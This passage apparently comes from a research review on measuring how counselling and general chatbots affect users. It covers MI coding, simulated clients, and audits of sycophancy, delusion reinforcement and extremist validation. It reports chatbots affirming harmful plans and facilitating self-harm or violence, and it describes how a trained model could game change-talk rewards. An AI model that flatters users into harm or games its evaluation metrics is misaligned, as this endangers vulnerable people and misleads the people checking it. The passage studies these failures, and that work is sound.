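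Cardozo and colleagues did not test the overall ratings. In *CAMI*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate good and bad human counselling sessions from the AnnoMI transcripts. Three of the paper's authors, two with counselling expertise, rated a smaller set.

| Rating | GPT-4o, good sessions | GPT-4o, bad sessions | People, good sessions | People, bad sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
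| Cultivating change talk | 2.85 | 2.43 | 4.06 | 1.68 |
| Softening sustain talk | 2.88 | 2.47 | 3.90 | 1.74 |

Human raters' average scores for good and bad sessions differed by more than two points on softening sustain talk, but GPT-4o's differed by only 0.4. The humans and GPT-4o rated different sets of sessions, though this seems unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy. A rater that gives nearly everything a score between 2 and 3 could easily miss a real difference between two chatbots.

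GPT-4o also gave CAMI, the counselling chatbot that Yang and colleagues built, a softening score of 2.86, almost the same as its score for good human sessions. The human assessors gave CAMI 3.32, clearly below their score for good human sessions, and complained that it kept reflecting the positive side of clients' problem behaviour. The softening scale should detect this fault, but GPT-4o's score did not show it.

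Newer models may be better raters. Before relying on one, an evaluator should check that it gives low scores to replies that people agree are harmful, even when the replies are friendly. The people doing the check should not know which model wrote each reply. The clinician training trial in *Virtual Standardized Patients vs Academic Training for Learning Motivational Interviewing Skills* used a similar precaution. Its MITI coders came from outside the research team and didn't know which training a clinician had received, or whether a recording came from before or after it.

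### High scores and annoyed users

*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (2026) describes Aimi, a chatbot based on Llama 3.3 70B. Before each reply, Aimi works out which stage of MI the conversation has reached, checks whether the user has gone off topic and plans a response. In the study, 18 adults in Singapore pretended to be physically inactive and had separate typed conversations with Aimi, a newly trained human coach and a scripted chatbot that offered clickable answers. One MI expert coded the transcripts with an older version of the MISC. The table shows medians.

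| Measure | Aimi | Novice coach | Scripted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Complex reflections, share of all reflections | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| MI-consistent behaviour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Empathy (1 to 7) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Percent change talk | 91% | 73% | 67% |

Scores for MI-consistent behaviour did not distinguish between Aimi, the human coach and the scripted chatbot. Even the scripted chatbot, which barely reflected, had a perfect median score. Aimi's lead over the human coach in reflections was not statistically significant. Its lead in percent change talk was significant, but the participants were acting, and two thirds of them already exercised as much as guidelines recommend.

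Participants' own ratings of the three conversations did not differ significantly. In their comments, several found Aimi's constant paraphrasing annoying or redundant. One asked for a suggestion and received one phrased as another question. Another thought the coach, not the user, should explain how walking helps.

The MITI allows a counsellor to give advice like this. If a client asks for an opinion, Moyers and colleagues code the answer as persuasion *with* permission, which isn't MI-inconsistent. But the answer doesn't count towards the MI-consistent total, while asking what the client thinks does. A developer who tuned a chatbot to raise that total could easily end up with one that responds to users' questions by asking its own.

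### Good replies that would score badly

Scoring replies is useful for safety tests mainly because it needs no real user. An evaluator can test how a model responds to a drinker in serious trouble without putting anyone at risk. Scoring replies also largely avoids the problem of attribution, since the model wrote them. If every model answers the same messages, a difference in scores can't be due to one model having easier users.

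However, the scores are not evidence that the replies affect anyone. CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, a page from the addiction research centre that hosts the manual, acknowledges that the MITI is too brief to measure client change talk. Jha and colleagues justify using it on the grounds that MI-consistent behaviour causes change talk, which predicts improvement. They cite the 2014 meta-analysis by Magill's team, but it found only a correlation between MI-consistent behaviour and change talk, and no significant association between change talk and improvement. A reply that scores 1 for softening sustain talk is still a bad reply, but the score doesn't measure how much harm it does.

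A high score doesn't mean a reply is safe, either, because the MITI measures how well a reply fits one style of counselling. Suppose the nightly drinker mentions taking sleeping pills with wine, and the model answers, "Don't take those together. The combination can stop you breathing." Moyers and colleagues count unrequested advice as persuasion and warnings as confrontation, so this reply would be MI-inconsistent. The same advice could count as persuasion with permission if the user had asked whether the combination was safe, but the users in most danger may not know to ask.

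A plain refusal would also score badly. If a user asks how to pass a breath test before driving to work, a reply that just declines doesn't address the user's reasons to change, and would probably score 1 for cultivating change talk. None of the MITI's ten behaviour codes gives credit for refusing.

The scale is least suitable in a crisis. A reply that tells a suicidal user to call emergency services immediately counts as unrequested advice and gets a lower partnership rating for taking charge, while a reply that tells the same user only they can decide what to do would earn credit for emphasising autonomy.

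One could fairly object that nobody should use the MITI for such cases, because it suits conversations about behaviour the user might change, such as drinking, gambling or skipping medication. Moyers and colleagues themselves say it is of limited value when the clinician doesn't want to steer the client towards a particular goal, or when the goal isn't a behaviour.

This answers the objection about refusals and crises, but not the one about sleeping pills, because that conversation is about the user's own drinking. The same problem arises if someone who has drunk heavily for years vows to stop tonight. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so a good reply would include a warning. If the target behaviour is "stop drinking", a rater could mistake the warning for an argument against change. Defining the target behaviour as "cut down safely" would help.

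Conversations can also change direction, as when the nightly drinker spends thirty messages on wine and sleep and then says they would rather not wake up. Evaluators therefore need to decide in advance when raters should stop using the MITI and instead check whether the model recognised the danger and directed the user to help.

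## Simulated clients as a test of counselling models

To test how clients would respond to a counselling model without recruiting people, evaluators use a *simulated client*, a language model instructed to play someone who is undecided about change. Scoring the counselling model's replies to fixed transcripts can't show how a client would have answered them. Zhu and colleagues point out that studies with real clients are slow and costly, and expose people to counsellors that may be incompetent. Simulated clients also make tests repeatable because they can start each conversation afresh, whereas a real smoker who tries two chatbots remembers the first while talking to the second.

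Zhu and colleagues built a simulator called Evoke-Sim to test *evoking*, the part of motivational interviewing in which the counsellor brings out a client's mixed feelings and then strengthens the reasons for change.

### How Evoke-Sim works

The simulated smokers are based on real smokers who had talked to the chatbot MIBot. A language model wrote profiles of 106 of these smokers from their transcripts, and 83 profiles remained after filtering. Each profile lists the smoker's background, motivations for change, barriers to change and possible next steps. In the paper's example, the client smokes ten cigarettes a day and feels stressed about work and childcare. The client wants to breathe better but gets immediate relief from cigarettes, and would consider one smoke-free break a day.

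At first, the model playing the client sees only the background. Fixed rules release the other items one at a time, and only when the counsellor asks about them. The conversation has to pass through three stages:

1. The client voices at least one piece of change talk and one of sustain talk within ten turns.
2. The client's *change score* reaches 3.
3. The client makes a commitment to change after discussing possible next steps.

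The change score covers the client's last ten turns, counted from the start of the second stage:

change score = turns with change talk − turns with sustain talk

If five turns contain change talk, two contain sustain talk and three are neutral, the score is 3 and the client moves on. The client also moves on if the first three turns of the second stage contain change talk.

The client ends the conversation if the score falls to a floor between −3 and −6. The floor is lower for smokers who rated their confidence, their readiness and the importance of quitting higher, so their simulated versions stay longer. The client also refuses to discuss next steps or commitment before the third stage, and leaves if the counsellor keeps asking.

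Another rule overrides these when a classifier detects that the counsellor is confronting the client or persuading without permission. The client must then express dismay. In the first stage, the client must also refuse to answer, and in later stages it must defend smoking, using a barrier from the profile if one is available.

### Two kinds of client and three counsellors

Zhu and colleagues compared Evoke-Sim with a simpler client that sees its whole profile from the start and has no rules about what to reveal. Each kind of client talked to three counsellors:

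- A confrontational counsellor, whose prompt calls for pressure and fear-based statements, and for pushing harder if the client hesitates.
- MIBot.
- MI-Evoke, which has MIBot's prompt but also sees the simulator's current stage, the change score and the code for the client's last remark.

The 83 profiles produced 498 conversations. GPT-5.2 played every client and counsellor, coded what both sides said and rated the counsellors. In the table, a final stage of 4 means the client made the commitment.

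| Client | Counsellor | Average final stage | Average final change score | Reached commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Confrontational | 3.71 | 4.7 | 89% |
| Simple | MIBot | 3.83 | 4.9 | 94% |
| Simple | MI-Evoke | 4.00 | 5.1 | 100% |
| Evoke-Sim | Confrontational | 1.49 | −2.0 | 0% |
| Evoke-Sim | MIBot | 2.49 | −0.9 | 23% |
| Evoke-Sim | MI-Evoke | 3.98 | 5.1 | 99% |

The simple client is of little use for comparing counsellors, because even the confrontational counsellor got it to commit 89% of the time. Evoke-Sim clearly separates all three counsellors.

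GPT-5.2's MITI ratings also depended on the client. With the same prompt, the confrontational counsellor scored 3.94 out of 5 for cultivating change talk with the simple client and 1.06 with Evoke-Sim. The rater probably credited the counsellor for what the client said. MIBot's score for softening sustain talk fell from 4.47 to 2.86, while its ratio of reflections to questions and its share of complex reflections hardly changed. Part of that drop may be warranted, since MIBot spent much of its time with Evoke-Sim discussing barriers. But comparing two models' automated MITI scores is risky unless both models were tested with the same clients.

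Zhu and colleagues also checked how often clients stated facts that were not in the visible part of their profile. With MIBot, this happened in 55% of the simple client's turns, 47% of Evoke-Sim's and 7% of the real smokers'. The figure for real smokers is low partly because the profiles came from those same conversations. With MI-Evoke, the rate was higher for Evoke-Sim (41%) than for the simple client (29%). Invented facts can affect the change score, because a made-up reason to quit counts as much as one that a real smoker gave.

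With MIBot, Evoke-Sim's clients took about 17 turns to reveal a quarter of their motivations, barriers and next steps, compared with 5 turns for the simple client. This result was almost inevitable because Evoke-Sim's rules release at most one item per turn, and only on request.

### Results that follow from the rules

The confrontational counsellor's failure with Evoke-Sim is also nearly inevitable. The counsellor used persuasion or confrontation about 12 times per conversation, and each time the rules required the simulated client to refuse or defend smoking. Without those rules, the same counsellor nearly always succeeded. The difference between 89% and 0% therefore comes from the simulator's design and provides no new evidence about smokers. Evoke-Sim is built on the assumption that skilful counselling shifts client talk towards change, so its results can't test that part of the technical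 hypothesis.

Research with real clients gives the assumption some support. In the 1993 trial, problem drinkers resisted more when counsellors confronted them. But Evoke-Sim makes the effect much stronger and more regular than it is in people. In the pooled studies, MI-inconsistent behaviour was only weakly correlated with sustain talk. Patients in the Dutch medication study seldom responded with sustain talk to remarks such as warnings and unrequested advice.

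Zhu and colleagues present Evoke-Sim as a research benchmark for telling good MI from poor MI. They don't claim that it predicts how smokers will behave, and say that further studies must establish whether it predicts results with human clients. Building the principles of MI into the simulated client is reasonable for a benchmark of this kind, just as a driving examiner may fail someone for running a red light without showing that a crash would have followed.

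However, an evaluator who only wants to detect persuasion and confrontation doesn't need a simulated client, because the classifier that triggers the client's refusals already counts both. Evoke-Sim is more useful for judging timing, such as whether a counsellor asks for a plan too early. MI-Evoke did far better than MIBot on timing, but it had access to the stage and score that determined whether it passed. This advantage isn't entirely unfair, because a program could estimate the stage and score from a real smoker's messages. But the thresholds are specific to the simulator, and a real smoker may be ready to plan at a score of 1 or still unready at 6. Testing MI-Evoke on a simulator with different rules would show how much of its lead depends on Evoke-Sim's.

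The rules also leave out the most important case for testing harmful chatbots, a counsellor that encourages smoking. All three counsellors aimed to get the client to quit. A counsellor that told the client they had earned a cigarette would not be persuading them to change or confronting them, so it might not trigger the override. Because the client leaves once sustain talk dominates, Evoke-Sim can't show how much a user's commitment to smoking would grow over a long, friendly conversation.

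### Clients that give in too easily

The simple client's readiness to commit is a common problem. *PatientAct* (2026) describes clients with the full profile in their prompt as fluent but too cooperative. They disclose readily, accept the therapist's reframing and resolve their problems within one session. According to *When Clients Stop Following* (2026), many simulated clients become compliant after a few turns, which creates "artificial signals of therapeutic progress". To avoid this problem, Jha and colleagues had models respond to real clinical transcripts instead of using simulated clients.

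Telling the model to be resistant doesn't solve the problem. *PatientAct* notes that a client with a fixed "resistant" style resists an empathic therapist as much as a dismissive one, so its responses can't be used to tell the two apart. Real resistance also varies by topic. Someone may talk freely about sleep problems but avoid childhood memories until they trust the therapist more. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) argues that changing the prompt produces only superficial difficulty, partly because the models' training data contains little authentic resistance.

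Evoke-Sim avoids this by making resistance depend on what the counsellor does, but its developers chose how resistance changes in response. *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025) instead describes learning from real datasets how clients' states change and what clients do next. This should reduce the circularity, because the data could contradict the theory. It would still be hard to learn how clients respond to counsellor behaviour that is rare in the data, such as encouraging the habit.

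### How simulated talk compares with real talk

Simulated clients can sound like real ones. *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (2024) reports that a simulated client's language style usually matched the person it was based on better than it matched another client played by the same model. But this comparison only measures wording, so a simulated smoker could use a real smoker's phrases and still agree to quit far sooner than the real smoker would.

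Evoke-Sim's simulated clients can be roughly compared with real smokers, because every motivation, barrier and next step in their profiles is one a real smoker told MIBot. When MIBot talked to the simulated clients, it drew out 90% of the barriers but only 32% of the motivations and 13% of the next steps. Real smokers' talk about changing was 59% change talk, whereas the simulated clients ended with slightly more sustain talk than change talk. The comparison isn't exact, because the original MIBot ran on an older model, but the simulated clients seem to leave out reasons to quit that real smokers volunteered. Such clients may be good for ranking counsellors, but their change scores are a poor estimate of how real users would respond.

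A simulated client can distort the counsellor's side of a transcript as well as the client's. In another comparison, *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026), the simulated clients disclosed their problems sooner and in a more structured way than people playing clients did, which led the counsellors to rely more on reflecting facts and do less to guide the conversation.

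*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks outside counselling. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models did not necessarily simulate people more faithfully. Switching to a newer model may therefore not make simulated clients more realistic.

Perhaps the most relevant evidence comes from medical advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* tested how well people handled medical scenarios with a language model's help, then repeated the experiment with language models as the patients. The simulated patients chose the right course of action more often than people did, and their results varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and condition, all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong. If simulated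 patients did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than another, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better, though that estimate was uncertain. Ten identical results with a simulated smoker may likewise be poor evidence of how ten real smokers would respond.

Human actors have similar limits. Bard, Forsberg and colleagues (2023) found in *Clinician motivational interviewing skills in ‘simulated’ and ‘real-life’ consultations differ* that MITI scores from simulated and real consultations were not interchangeable. Both could predict how much change talk real clients produced, but at different thresholds of skill. Simulated clients might be useful once researchers know what a given score means for real users. For Evoke-Sim, researchers could test several chatbots on both simulated and real smokers and see whether the rankings match.

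### Training counsellors with simulated clients

The limits of simulated clients matter more when developers use the clients to train a counselling model, because the model can learn to exploit whichever of the clients' quirks earn a reward.

In *ChatThero*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot for people recovering from addiction. They based the simulated patients on anonymised Reddit posts and made them easy, medium or hard to help. Between sessions, another program added stressful events such as a family conflict. The chatbot was first trained to imitate synthetic dialogues and then trained on pairs of candidate replies, which GPT-4o had ranked for empathy, clinical relevance, safety and concreteness. This second stage therefore rewarded the replies that GPT-4o ranked higher, whether or not the patient then produced change talk.

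The main result, however, depends on what the simulated patients said. Their motivation rose from 2.39 to 4.10 on a five-point scale, and their confidence from 1.52 to 3.19. GPT-4o also gave these scores, so a bias towards certain styles could have helped the chatbot in both training and testing. Even in the simulation, the hardest patients tended to lose their gains between sessions.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, trained a health-coaching model and its simulated client together. GPT-5.4-mini scored each of the coach's replies for empathy, cultivating change talk and softening sustain talk. Training favoured coach replies that led to high scores, both immediately and later in the conversation, and client remarks that led to low scores for the coach.

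Training soon led the simulated client to exploit a weakness in the scoring rules. A coach that tries to draw out change talk from a distressed client can score only 1 or 2 for doing so. By the eighth round of training, 82.5% of the client's turns were emotional, up from 13.5% at the start. Long and colleagues describe emotional turns as the easiest way to lower the coach's score. The change made it harder for the coach to score well, but it didn't necessarily make the client more like a real person who is struggling to change.

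The coach's lead over GPT-5.5 was largest with the client used in its training, where its average rating was 0.92 points higher than that of GPT-5.5 prompted with the scoring rules. With two clients not used in its training, the lead was less than 0.1 points, and with a third the coach scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5. According to the same judge, the coach avoided errors such as unrequested advice much more reliably than GPT-5.5. An MI practitioner agreed with the judge on 62 of 80 pairs of replies (77.5%), but these pairs had the largest score gaps and so should have been the easiest to judge.

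In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) used simulated clients for testing but not for training. They trained a small model to write a counsellor's likely reasoning, which a larger model then uses to compose a reply. They rewarded the small model for covering the required topics, being coherent, and matching reasoning that a language model had reconstructed from good human sessions. What the client said afterwards did not affect the reward. In tests with simulated clients, the system evoked motivation to change in 46.8% of sessions, compared with 31.5% for GPT-4o with a basic prompt. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these clients may not capture the intricacies of real clinical conversations.

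A chatbot can also learn a simulator's patterns from training data. In *KMI*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 Korean counselling dialogues and trained a chatbot on them. The simulated client was prompted to use change talk whenever the counsellor had inspired a willingness to change and it suited the conversation. GPT-4 determined when these conditions were met, so the dialogues reflect its predictions about which counsellor remarks should inspire that willingness.

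### Whether a model could learn to extract agreement

None of these systems was rewarded directly for change talk, but the health coach was rewarded for it indirectly, because the scores of its later replies also counted. Long and colleagues explain that an open question may score only moderately itself but elicit change talk, which makes it easier for the coach's next replies to score well.

Rewarding a model for Evoke-Sim's change score would make the incentive explicit. Zhu and colleagues did not do this, but their coding rules show how a model could exploit such a reward. A client's agreement with a counsellor's change talk counts as change talk. If a simulated smoker has mentioned wanting to breathe better, the counsellor could reflect this in three slightly different ways, get a "yes, I would" each time and reach a score of 3. The client would have no reason to object, because reflections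 don't trigger the rule against persuasion. In the third stage, the counsellor could ask about next steps, and the rules would release one for the client to suggest. This would count as a commitment, since the coding rules include even ideas for how to change.

A model could also raise the score by avoiding discussion of barriers, since each one the client mentions lowers it. Clients disclosed 49% of their barriers to MI-Evoke and 90% to MIBot, although MI-Evoke succeeded far more often. Avoiding barriers may be good technique, because MI counsellors try not to dwell on sustain talk. But if a real smoker relies on cigarettes to get through stressful shifts, a plan that never mentions the shifts will probably fail.

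A developer could make this kind of gaming harder by giving no credit for bare agreement or repeated reasons, and by testing the model on clients from a different simulator. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that models playing users tend to be predictable and cooperative, so two simulators may well share this weakness. A stronger test would randomly assign real smokers to the chatbot from before or after training and count how many cigarettes they smoke a month later. If the trained version drew out more change talk but its users smoked just as much, it would have learned to get people to say they would change without helping them change.

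## General-purpose chatbots and users' harmful plans or habits

People who mention a gambling habit or a plan for revenge to a chatbot are usually using a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, not a counselling program. No published study seems to have applied MISC or CLEAR to ordinary assistant conversations about harmful behaviour. The closest case is the plain version of Llama 3 in the diet experiment by Bak and colleagues. Other researchers have used their own codes to study assistants, but these mostly describe the model's replies.

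### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three sets of messages. The first set was 3,027 requests for personal advice. The second was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong. The third was 6,560 statements about harmful or unlawful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. A language model then labelled whether each reply explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned.

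The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure seems to be in percentage points, because people affirmed none of the Reddit posts and a relative increase from zero is undefined. The models affirmed 51% of those posts. On requests for advice, people affirmed 39% of actions, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The models affirmed 47% of the harmful or unlawful statements.

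These rates exclude replies that took no explicit side. For the harmful statements, the median model had 1,432 replies that took a side. If it answered all 6,560 statements, it affirmed about one in ten. The 47% therefore measures how often models affirm a harmful statement when they take a side, and overstates how often a user with a harmful plan will hear approval.

Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) got a much more reassuring result in *The Company You Keep*. They wrote 192 messages in which a user describes manipulative, self-important or callous behaviour and asks for approval. They classified four models' replies as reinforcing, corrective, ambivalent or refusing, a scheme partly inspired by the way motivational interviewing researchers code therapists. About 90% of replies were corrective and only 4% were reinforcing.

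Two of the four models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were newer than many that Cheng and colleagues tested, which could explain part of the difference. The definition of "corrective" probably also contributes. One user, who reports a brother's and sister's money troubles to their parents, asked whether it is natural for the parents to trust this user more. GPT-5's reply began "Short answer: yes" and then suggested fairer ways of doing it. Henestrosa and colleagues present this reply as corrective, but Cheng and colleagues might well have counted it as affirming the action.

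Mild cases revealed more problems than serious ones. Qwen3-Next, a freely downloadable model, corrected every user who described a serious transgression but reinforced 23% of those who described something ambiguous. Testing only serious cases could miss most of these problems.

### What a sycophantic reply did to users

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that Reddit readers had judged against them, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a sycophantic or nonsycophantic model for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were after the sycophantic replies, on a scale from 1 to 7.

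| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label changed these effects significantly. People also rated the sycophantic replies as better and said they were more likely to come back for advice, so a developer who tunes a model on user ratings could make it more sycophantic without meaning to.

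Because the researchers assigned people to the models at random, the difference in ratings is good evidence that the replies influenced the ratings. Counting sustain talk in chat logs could not establish this. But people rated their intentions straight after the conversation, and nobody checked who later apologised. In earlier studies of smokers and cannabis users, what people said or intended after a typed conversation either predicted their behaviour poorly or was not tested against it.

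Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read nonsycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. This is the closest the study comes to coding what users say. If the target behaviour were making amends, an MI coder would probably label many of those admissions as change talk.

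### Harmful compared with what?

Ben M. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that the experiments can't show whether sycophantic chatbots leave people worse off, because that depends on what they would have done otherwise. In one experiment, researchers instructed the nonsycophantic model to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." Few people would otherwise have taken their quarrel to such a critic. They might have called a friend, who could easily have been more sycophantic than the chatbot. The comparison with human replies has a similar weakness, because most of those replies came from internet strangers and advice columnists.

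Tappin uses experiments on loneliness to illustrate that how helpful a chatbot seems depends on what it is compared with. People who talked to GPT-3 for 15 minutes felt less lonely afterwards, while people who watched YouTube or sat with their thoughts did not. But talking to an anonymous stranger online helped about as much as talking to GPT-3.

I find this persuasive as an objection to claims about what chatbots are doing to society.

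It is weaker when a developer is choosing between two versions of a model, because the alternative to each version is the other.

Even for that purpose, the experiments lack a neutral condition. The ratings could differ because the sycophantic model inflated people's confidence, or only because the critical model made them doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. A drinker might likewise take a chatbot's answer to a question about wine as approval if it doesn't mention their drinking.

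Without a chatbot, a gambler might turn to a worried sister, a betting forum or nobody. An evaluator could ask users what they would have done instead, though they may not know. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from social media research, such as paying some people to stop using a service for a while and comparing them with people who keep using it.

### Chat logs from 19 people who reported harm

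Experiments with volunteers can't safely reproduce the worst cases. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. Many came through a support group. The researchers kept only logs with signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the chatbot was conscious or that the user had invented faster-than-light travel. One person died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

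The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes, then cut them to 28 over three rounds of trial coding. Eighteen codes describe the chatbot and ten the user:

| Subject | Codes for the chatbot | Codes for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 6, including praise, dismissing counterevidence and calling the user's ideas historic | None |
| Relationship | 2, romantic interest and friendship | 2, the same |
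| Self-harm and violence | 6, for acknowledging the feelings, discouraging the act or facilitating it | 2, suicidal thoughts and violent thoughts |
| Delusions | 4, including claims to be conscious and endorsing a delusion | 4, including treating the chatbot as a person |
| Mental health | None | 2, isolation and a diagnosis |

Gemini 3 Flash applied the codes, using three earlier messages as context. The researchers checked its coding by labelling 560 messages themselves. Kappa was 0.61 among the researchers and 0.57 between Gemini and their majority label, which is respectable for such subjective codes. But Gemini applied codes too often. In the half of the sample drawn at random, it found 49 matches and the researchers found 25. Percentages based on its labels, such as the 15.5% of user messages coded as delusional, could therefore be much too high. One person also wrote or received 31%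 of all the messages, so totals across the logs depend heavily on that person.

Moore and colleagues checked every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed suicidal thoughts in 69 and violent thoughts in 82. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. They discouraged violence in only 17% of the violent cases. The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged violence, 17% and 33%.

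Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Romance may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to become romantic. Without a comparison group, the logs also can't be used to estimate how often the same chatbot behaviour leaves other users unharmed.

### Two audits with scripted users

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, an audit that tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta with simulated users instead of patients. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each user wanted one of six things, such as agreement with a distorted belief or support for a risky action. Running each of the 30 combinations three times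 with each model produced 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored each reply from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, including sycophancy, reinforcing harmful beliefs, enabling risky actions and playing down symptoms. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation as a whole. Twenty-seven clinicians rated a sample of replies, and their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the automated scores and 0.41 with one another. The automated scores therefore match a clinician's ratings about as well as another clinician's would, but both correlations are too low to rely much on the score for a single reply.

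Replies were most concerning when the simulated user had psychosis or mania. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average for concerning behaviour (1.02) and Grok 4 the highest. When the researchers had GPT-5 play the users and do the scoring, Claude's average rose to 1.9. They compare this with GPT-5's 3.02 from the original judge, so the two scores come from different judges.

In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, used people to play the users. Two analysts held parallel conversations with ten chatbots about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, posing as someone who was curious, already convinced or ready to act. Each conversation began with two fixed prompts, and then the analysts could improvise. Both analysts coded all 1,800 replies by type and gave each a risk score from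 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements.

Slightly more than half of the replies challenged the user's harmful framing. Another 19% validated it uncritically and 9% actively encouraged it, mostly because of Arya, a chatbot from the fringe social network Gab. Arya gave 162 high-risk replies out of 180, compared with about one in 30 for the mainstream chatbots. Among the mainstream products, the companion apps Nomi and Replika validated users uncritically most often, in 49% and 42% of replies.

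Grok 4 performed worst in SIM-VAIL, but in the radicalisation test it had the highest share of replies that challenged the user and offered detailed guidance or resources (76%). Evidently, a model's performance on one kind of harm does not reliably predict its performance on another.

In both audits, risk rose as conversations went on. In the radicalisation test, the mainstream chatbots' average risk rose from 1.6 to 2.1. This may mean safeguards weaken over time, but the testers' methods could also produce a rise. The analysts pressed harder where they found a weakness, and a SIM-VAIL conversation ended once the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, so its last reply was likely to be the worst.

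### What the two kinds of code would add to each other

The audits measure what a chatbot does but not how the user responds. A reviewer raised this problem in the peer review file for *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. Weilnhammer and colleagues had argued that chatbots and vulnerable users draw each other into loops. The reviewer replied that showing a loop would require evidence of causation in both directions and "some quantitative metric of user behavior."

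The researchers ran two experiments. In the first, they found the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, rewrote the user message before it to be calmer, and had the chatbot answer again. The new answer was much less concerning. In the second, they left the user's message alone and rewrote the chatbot's reply. The chatbot's later replies were also less concerning, by about 0.4 points out of 10 over the next five turns.

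Both experiments score only the chatbot. Coding the user's next message for change talk and sustain talk would measure how the user responds. This would mean little with SIM-VAIL's simulated users, who are instructed to steer towards a failure, so the test would need real people. The live chats in the *Science* study would be a good place to start, because they contain up to 6,400 messages from people randomly assigned to one of two models. Coders could check whether the two groups' talk about making amends diverged during the conversation, and whether that talk predicted the ratings at the end.

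With MI codes, a coder would also record users' doubts. None of the ten user codes in the chat-log study covers a user who begins to question a delusion. One participant showed the chatbot articles and other people's accounts that contradicted its claims about AI consciousness, and the chatbot dismissed them. The study's codes cover the dismissal but not the user's attempt to check the claims. A coder trained in MI would look for both, because an opportunity to strengthen doubt is much like an opportunity to strengthen change talk.

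Coding the direction of a reflection would also be useful. Moore and colleagues count restating what the user said as a form of sycophancy, and found it in 36% of chatbot messages. MISC's plus and minus signs for reflections would distinguish restating a user's doubts from restating a delusion.

The audit codes also cover things that MI coders would treat as neutral or not record, such as suicidal thoughts, dependence on the chatbot and a chatbot's claim to love the user. They can also help separate sympathy with a person from agreement with a harmful plan, which MISC's support code doesn't distinguish. Dukić and colleagues recorded emotional validation separately from a reply's main stance. Validation appeared in 39% of replies that offered counterarguments but only 4% of those that encouraged extremism. Most of the encouraging replies came from Arya, which seldom used emotional language,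 so the contrast may not hold for other chatbots. Still, it is a good reason not to treat warmth itself as a warning sign.

### A gambler's conversation, coded both ways

Suppose a user writes, "I'm £600 down this month. I should probably stop. But I know this league better than the bookies do." The assistant answers, "You clearly know this league, and everyone has a bad month. I'd stick to the matches you've researched." The user writes back, "Exactly. It's not as if I'm betting the rent. I'm putting £200 on Saturday's match."

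With "stop betting" as the target, the user's six utterances would receive these codes:

| Utterance | Code |
|---|---|
| "I'm £600 down this month." | Reason to change |
| "I should probably stop." | Reason to change |
| "I know this league better than the bookies do." | Reason to carry on |
| "Exactly." | Borrowed sustain talk |
| "It's not as if I'm betting the rent." | Other sustain talk |
| "I'm putting £200 on Saturday's match." | Commitment to carry on |

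Percent change talk falls from 67% in the first message to zero in the second. The assistant's reply would probably look like this under the different schemes:

| Scheme | Likely coding of the reply |
|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Affirms the user's action |
| Moore and colleagues | Praise, and dismissing counterevidence |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Raised scores for sycophancy, enabling risky action and playing down risk |
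| Dukić and colleagues | Uncritical validation, or encouragement if the betting advice counts as a push |
| MISC | A reflection of sustain talk, support, and advice without permission |

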